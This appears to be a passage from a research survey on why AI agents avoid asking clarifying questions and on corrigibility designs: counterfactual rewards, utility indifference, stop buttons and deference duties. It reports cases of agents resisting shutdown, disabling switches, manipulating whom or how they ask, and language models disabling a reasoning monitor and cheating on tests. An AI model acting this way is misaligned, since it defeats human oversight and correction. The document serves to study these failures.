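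Training methods may explain much of language models' reluctance to ask, without such a rule. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that the usual way of collecting human ratings contributes to this reluctance. Raters compare single replies, so they judge a question before anybody has answered it, and a complete answer that guesses what the user meant looks better. A model that asks during training therefore gives up the rating that a plausible guess would have earned. The paper instead has simulated users answer the question first and then judge the model's next reply. Models trained this way gave better answers to ambiguous questions.

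Later work supports the suspicion without proving it. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models asked for clarification on fewer than 11 percent of queries that lacked essential information. An instruction that encouraged questions raised one model's rate on the vaguest queries from 2 to 47 percent, so the model, Qwen3.5-27B, could already ask more often than it did. Training that rewarded useful questions raised that rate to 91 percent, while the model still asked about only 5 percent of complete queries. The paper attributes the models' failure to ask to training that rewards direct answers, but it didn't test this by retraining a model without those rewards.

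Training a model to reason at length can also make it less likely to abstain when it can't answer a question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that have no good answer or omit essential information. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24 percent worse at abstaining, on average.

### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments tests the theory of riggable learning directly, because the models aren't learning their reward during the task. In SAFE, the prompt states the payoffs, and a hidden problem can make the launch fail whether or not the model looked for it. Tang and colleagues likewise score every plan against the true facts, including facts the agent never asked about. Because the reward is fixed in both cases, how often the models avoid evidence can't confirm or refute the theory.

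A direct test would need a model that is unsure what a person wants and can ask them for free. The experimenters would then compare two scoring rules: a fixed reward, and a riggable rule under which the person's wish counts only if the model asks. The two rules lead to different predictions about how much the model would give up to ask. With the payoffs of the child who may become a banker or a doctor, and an even default, the amounts are:

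| Chance of hearing "banker" | Fixed reward | Even default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |

A negative number means that the experimenters would have to compensate the model for asking. A model that overlooks the option to ask, or habitually answers at once, should skip asking about equally often in every row and under both rules. The last row is the most informative, because neither tendency would lead a model to give up 5 points for an answer it already knows.

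Researchers could adapt existing experiments for this purpose, such as the vehicle-routing tasks. The judge could score a plan by the outdated records unless the agent had asked about the change. Asking whether vehicle 1 had to be back early could then make the agent's task harder. If the agent avoided that question but still asked about the harmless look-alike, inattention would be a poor explanation.

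Two other projects already have an assistant that is uncertain about a fixed goal. The assistants in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) are language models that use the value of information to decide when to ask about a user's intent. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains its assistants by reinforcement learning. Adding a default to either would allow a comparison between a fixed reward and a riggable one.

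It would also matter whether the model read the scoring rule in a prompt or learned it in training. Stating the rule in a prompt would test only whether the model responds to an explicit incentive, as the SAFE models responded to the penalty for looking. To find out whether the incentive can shape a model's habits, researchers would have to train one copy under each rule and test both on new tasks that don't mention points.

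Ordinary training might already contain such a default. When a model guesses what a user wants instead of asking, a rater who sees only the guess can judge it by how plausible it looks, but a user who has just explained what they want can compare the reply with their explanation. If guesses get higher ratings than replies to the same requests after clarification, the model gets more reward for not finding out what the user wanted. Developers who have both kinds of rating could compare them without training a new model.

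## Designs that remove the reason not to ask

A reward learner avoids a penalty-free question only when it expects a higher score from staying silent than from asking. Designers can lower the score for silence, add reward to offset unwelcome answers, or require the agent to ask. Some of these changes also remove the agent's reason to ask.

### Scoring silence by the forecast

The simplest fix is to replace the child's evenly weighted default reward with its own forecast, $p\,R_B + (1-p)\,R_D$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the answer "banker". The child then never scores better by staying silent than by asking.

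Armstrong and colleagues give a general recipe for making a riggable process unriggable. The designers choose a reference policy and work out the expected reward function under it. Whenever the agent does something else, they add a correction that restores that expected reward function. If the reference policy is to ask the parent, the correction for silence is

$$\left(p-\tfrac12\right)(R_B - R_D),$$

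which turns the even default into the forecast. The recipe also covers parents who disagree. Suppose the mother is certain to say "banker", the father is certain to say "doctor", and the reference policy is to ask the mother. The correction for asking the father is then $R_B - R_D$, so a child that hears "doctor" from him still ends up with $R_B$ and gains nothing by choosing between them.

A poor choice of reference policy makes the answers useless. If the reference policy is silence, the designers have to correct the reward the child gets when it asks instead. At $p = 0.3$, a child that hears "doctor" gets $0.2\,R_B + 0.8\,R_D$, under which banking is worth 2 points and medicine 0.8. It becomes a banker whatever the parent says. The process is unriggable only because this correction cancels most of the answer's effect.

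The forecast also has to be the agent's own. Suppose the designers set the default with a separate prediction model, which gives "banker" a probability of $q$ while the child believes $p$. Asking is worth $1 + 9p$, and silence is worth $10q$ once $q$ is above 1/11. The child therefore avoids the question whenever $q$ exceeds $p$ by more than $(1-p)/10$. If the child is sure the answer is "doctor", an estimate of 11 percent from the designers' model is enough to keep it silent. An agent that notices a clue before the model is updated can gain from the delay.

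### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a stronger repair, which they illustrate with an envelope. If people tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't affect the contents. If they tell it to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the message itself. But people could instead tell it to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

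To apply this to a learning process $\rho$, the designers choose a fixed policy $\pi$. For each environment $\mu$, they define

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

The formula uses the output $\rho$ would have given for the history of an agent following $\pi$ in that environment. It doesn't include the real agent's actions, so the new process is uninfluenceable. If the fixed policy is to ask, a child that stays silent keeps its belief $p$, as it does under the forecast default.

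The two repairs give different results in the chess game where an agent may swap its reward before a coin toss. That process is already unriggable, so the algebraic recipe adds no correction, and the agent still swaps and loses on purpose. The counterfactual method, with "don't swap" as the fixed policy, rewards the agent for winning with its own side whether or not it swaps. The comparison agent in the gridworld experiment also used the counterfactual method, with a fixed policy of walking three squares east to the mother.

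*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) explains the method with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent may have a reason to tamper with something if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. When an agent learns its reward as it acts, such a path usually runs through people's feedback. In the counterfactual design, the reward depends on what actually happens and on the feedback people would have given under a safe fixed policy, so no path runs from the agent's choices to its reward function. Real feedback can affect the reward only by informing the agent's later actions, so the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative.

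In one example, a robot can collect rocks and diamonds for a user who may like or dislike each. An expert reports the user's tastes correctly, while a fool approves of everything. A robot that takes feedback at face value usually scores more by asking the fool and collecting both. The counterfactual robot has a safe policy that visits only the half of the map where the expert lives, so it tries to work out what the expert would say. The fool's approval doesn't change its reward.

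This robot also has a reason to keep its access to the expert, because real answers help it predict the hypothetical ones. But it needs a good model of events that never happen, and its designers need a fixed policy that is both safe and informative. If the fixed policy were to stay silent, the child would have the even mixture forever. Everitt and Hutter suggest training the safe policy in a simulation until it is reasonably competent but still below human level.

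The method also gives people less control than they might expect. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that is meant to give wristbands to adults at a concert. It later earns reward by serving drinks to people who wear them, so it gives everyone a wristband. The designers could instead reward it for serving people who would have had a wristband if it had always checked their ID. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. But if a manager removed a drunk customer's wristband, the robot would still get the same reward for serving that customer, because the reward no longer depends on the real wristband.

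Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore offer a variant for cases where people want real control. Human staff check the ID of a random one percent of customers, and the drinks reward counts only for those customers. The robot can't influence whom the staff select or how old those people are. If it also can't tell which customers the staff checked, it has to treat every customer as possibly one of them.

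A fixed policy protects the reward from manipulation, but it can also exclude useful lessons. If the agent's own work leads people to discover something and change their minds, their new opinion counts only if they would have reached it under the fixed policy.

### Compensating the agent for a change

Indifference methods let the answer change the agent's reward function but cancel the answer's effect on its score. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. An AI that expects this will take control of the detonator first. Armstrong proposes making the AI value being blown up as much as not being blown up.

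The method needs a random event that decides whether the explosives go off. For a given history up to that event, let $E_1$ be the possible worlds where they go off and $E_0$ those where they don't, and let $U$ be the average utility over a set of worlds. In each world $\omega$ where they go off, the designers replace the utility $u(\omega)$ with

$$u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

Both sets of worlds then have the same average, so the AI gains nothing by changing the chance of an explosion. The designers can do this without understanding $u$, and they can make the explosives almost certain to work. The AI's beliefs stay accurate, but it acts as if the explosives would fail.

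The same formula works for the agent with a stop button, which gets 10 points for working and 1 for shutting down. If the programmers press the button, the correction is $-1 + 10 = 9$, so the agent gets 10 points either way. It no longer loses points by asking whether to stop, and giving up 1 point to disable the button would lower its score to 9. If it finds a way to earn 20 points by working, the correction rises to 19.

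Armstrong later extended the idea to any change of values. *Proper value learning through indifference* compares it to persuading a donor to switch charities. Someone who gives £10 a day to one charity, and thinks another does a tenth as much good, loses nothing by switching if somebody else gives £9 to the first. An agent can receive its compensation directly in points. When it changes from a utility function $u$ to another function $v$, its overall utility changes from $u + C$ to

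$$v - \mathbb{E}[v \mid u \to v] + \mathbb{E}[u \mid u \to u] + C,$$

where $C$ is left over from earlier changes. The arrow $u \to v$ means that the change happens, and $u \to u$ that something blocks it. The first expectation is what the agent expects to score under $v$ after the change, and the second is what it would have scored under $u$ without one.

At the moment of change, the expected value of $v$ is $\mathbb{E}[v \mid u \to v]$, so the first two terms cancel on average. The agent is left with $\mathbb{E}[u \mid u \to u] + C$, which is what it would have expected if it had kept $u$. This holds for any new function, so the agent gains nothing by blocking the change, inviting it or steering it towards an easier function. Until the change, it acts as if it would keep $u$ forever, and afterwards it pursues $v$.

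An earlier version of the formula subtracted the wrong expectation, the expected score under $u$ after the change. If $v$ was $u$ minus 10 points, the agent would lose 10 points by switching to $v$, even though both functions led to the same behaviour, so it would resist the switch.

For the child with an even default, compensation makes every answer worth 5 points. After "doctor", the child's reward is $R_D - 1 + 5$ and it becomes a doctor. After "banker", its reward is $R_B - 10 + 5$ and it becomes a banker. Silence is also worth 5, so the child has no reason to avoid the question, but no reason to ask it either. If asking loses the child even a hundredth of a point, it becomes a banker without asking, even when it knows the parent would say "doctor". The answer can then change the child's reward only if someone volunteers it.

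Everitt and Hutter describe a similar agent, which plans as if future feedback will never change its reward function. In the world of rocks and diamonds, it may wander until it happens to meet the expert or the fool. They call an agent weakly corrigible if it tolerates correction, which is all that indifference provides. They call it strongly corrigible if it also maintains people's ability to correct it and avoids changes that would be hard to reverse.

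Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets a further goal of an AI that wants to preserve its switch without wanting to prevent or cause a press. An agent that is only indifferent might dismantle the switch for raw materials. Armstrong credits Soares and colleagues with the related objections that the agent may not preserve the machinery that updates its values and may build other agents without it.

The agent can also ruin its own future. Suppose a parent will tell the child "doctor" tomorrow, and today the child can sell its place at medical school for a hundredth of a point. The sale eliminates all the reward available under $R_D$, but the expectation that the formula subtracts falls by the same amount. The child would have become a banker under the even mixture anyway, so it sells. Armstrong accepts that indifference requires this behaviour, though it may be undesirable.

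The compensation isn't secure either. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent could delete the corrective reward without expecting to gain or lose anything.

### Rewarding the agent for learning

Indifference removes the incentive to ask, so designers might add a bonus for learning. *Proper value learning through indifference* recommends keeping this bonus in a separate, adjustable module, because an agent that strongly wants better values may find dangerous ways to get them.

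Armstrong warns that a bonus gives the agent a reason to avoid some answers again. Suppose a child whose default matches its forecast has heard from its mother and is 90 percent sure that "banker" is right. It gets 3 extra points if it ends up at least 90 percent sure of its reward function. Asking its father too would leave it either certain or 80 percent sure, with equal probability. It would become a banker in both cases, so his answer can't improve its choice. But asking cuts the expected bonus from 3 points to 1.5, so the child doesn't ask him.

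Such fears depend on the shape of the bonus, though Armstrong calls them inevitable. If the bonus is a convex function of the agent's belief, Jensen's inequality applies to it just as it does to the child's score, so free evidence can never lower the average bonus, provided that the agent's present belief equals its expected future belief. For example, a bonus proportional to the probability of the likelier reward function has the same average before and after this child asks its father. The agent would still give up other reward for answers that don't change what it does.

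A flat bonus for asking has a different problem when the default is riggable. The table shows how many points a child would give up to ask under several designs. A negative number means the child would have to be given points to ask.

| Chance of hearing "banker" | Even default | Forecast or counterfactual | Indifference | Even default, 4-point bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
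| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

A bonus of 4 points is just enough to stop the child from avoiding the answer "doctor", but it also makes a child that is certain of "banker" give up 9 points to hear that answer.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) reports this kind of excess in a small simulated world. An agent was rewarded for picking fruit, whether ripe or unripe. If it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it received an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. Agents that got a large extra reward for updates often ignored ripe fruit next to them and went after the supervised fruit.

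### Requiring the agent to ask

A duty to ask makes waiting for approval more important than anything the agent could gain by acting alone. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds such a duty from five separate scores. The agent gets +1 for waiting for a person's decision, and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off. The other scores cover keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5$ in that order. If task scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, the weights have to satisfy

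$$2\alpha_1 > 2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5.$$

The left side is what the agent loses by acting instead of waiting, and the right side is the most it could gain in truthfulness, caution and task performance. In a single round, waiting is therefore always the best policy, however confident the agent is and however often the person makes mistakes.

In the file-deletion game of Garber and colleagues, the duty lowers the average score by three quarters of a point if the assistant can't describe its code to the user. Nayebi lets the assistant send messages, and if a message can name the type of code, the duty doesn't lower the score. The duty guarantees that the person gets to decide, but the outcome still depends on how well they decide. Nayebi proves that an agent can be fully correctable and still do harm on average, and adds the assumption that the person refuses whenever they expect an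 action to be worse than stopping.

The guarantee for longer tasks is much narrower. It allows for errors in the learned scores, but it requires three safety margins to exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5),$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight that the agent gives to the next round relative to the current one. One of these margins is at most $\alpha_4$, and the sum in brackets is more than $4\alpha_4$. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9, which describes an agent that hardly plans ahead. Larger weights don't help, because the sum grows with them.

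In Nayebi's model, waiting for approval is a single action, but a real agent can choose whom to ask, when and in what words. Armstrong lists ways an agent could get the answer it prefers, such as asking when people are tired, using ambiguous language or posing hypothetical cases that invite the wrong generalisation. Everitt and Hutter imagine a robot that tells its user that people who ask for rocks instead of diamonds will enjoy great comfort in the afterlife. Nayebi's score for truthfulness would penalise that lie, but not the decision to ask someone who is tired. For language models, Nayebi suggests measuring deference by the probability that the model produces a stop token. That could measure whether a model pauses, but not whether anyone understood what they were approving. The duty removes the reason not to ask only if its definition of asking excludes questions designed to get a particular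 answer.

### Scoring the agent as if it refused updates

Hudson combines a form of indifference with a small bonus. The transformation starts with almost any goal. With every action, it lets the agent choose freely whether to accept or refuse updates from its designers. It scores the action by how well the original goal would be served if the agent refused updates, even if the agent accepts them. Accepting earns a small bonus $\delta$. The agent gets its whole reward when it chooses the action, before carrying it out, and gives no weight to later rewards. It can still act on long-term plans because the score is a prediction of long-term results.

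For the agent with a stop button, leaving the button alone scores 10 and disabling it scores 9, both calculated as if the agent would refuse to stop. With a bonus of $\delta = 0.1$ for being willing to accept an update, the best choice is to leave the button alone and accept, for 10.1 points, even if the programmers are certain to press it. The agent earns the bonus whether or not an update arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

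The transformed agent still has no reason to ask whether it should stop. If asking lowered its score by a hundredth of a point, it would do better by staying silent. Hudson also notes that the agent may block updates when doing so doesn't lower its score, so designers must ensure that interference always does. An extension penalises the agent for creating other agents that resist correction, but it requires a list of the actions that would create them.

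In a gridworld test, an agent could reach its goal only by crossing a tile that might trigger a shutdown. Agents trained with the transformation usually behaved as intended, while agents given standard training, extra rewards for updates or a hard-coded rule to accept updates almost never did.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, using coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When their stated goal was to pass the tests and they knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73 percent of runs. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, they disabled it in 1 percent. They still cheated in 92 percent of those runs, because the transformation leaves the original goal in place. The experiment changed only the prompt,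 so it shows that models can follow such a goal when the prompt describes it, but not that training would instil it.

### Changing the rule later

A forecast or counterfactual rule gives an agent a reason to ask, but the designers have to get the rule right in advance. If they fix the wrong policy, the agent scores every future by that policy, so letting them replace it would lower the agent's score. Allowing changes while the agent runs almost certainly makes the process riggable again.

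Everitt and Hutter suggest combining two designs. The agent would learn about a fixed reward in the ordinary way, which gives it a reason to ask. It would also plan as if nobody will ever change its rule for interpreting answers, so that it doesn't resist when somebody does. If the designers mistakenly tell the robot that the fool is as reliable as the expert, it may ask both and average their answers. The robot won't resist if the designers notice the mistake and correct the rule, but it has no reason to point out the mistake or to protect their means of fixing it.

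The designers must also decide which changes the agent should accept. Hudson warns that whoever controls the update channel could redirect an AI from broadly useful goals to private ones. A reader of *Proper value learning through indifference* objected that an indifferent AI would not resist a saboteur changing its values. The reply was that the AI would accept changes only through processes its designers had specified, such as certain conversations with certain people. The designers would have to define those conversations and people before switching it on.
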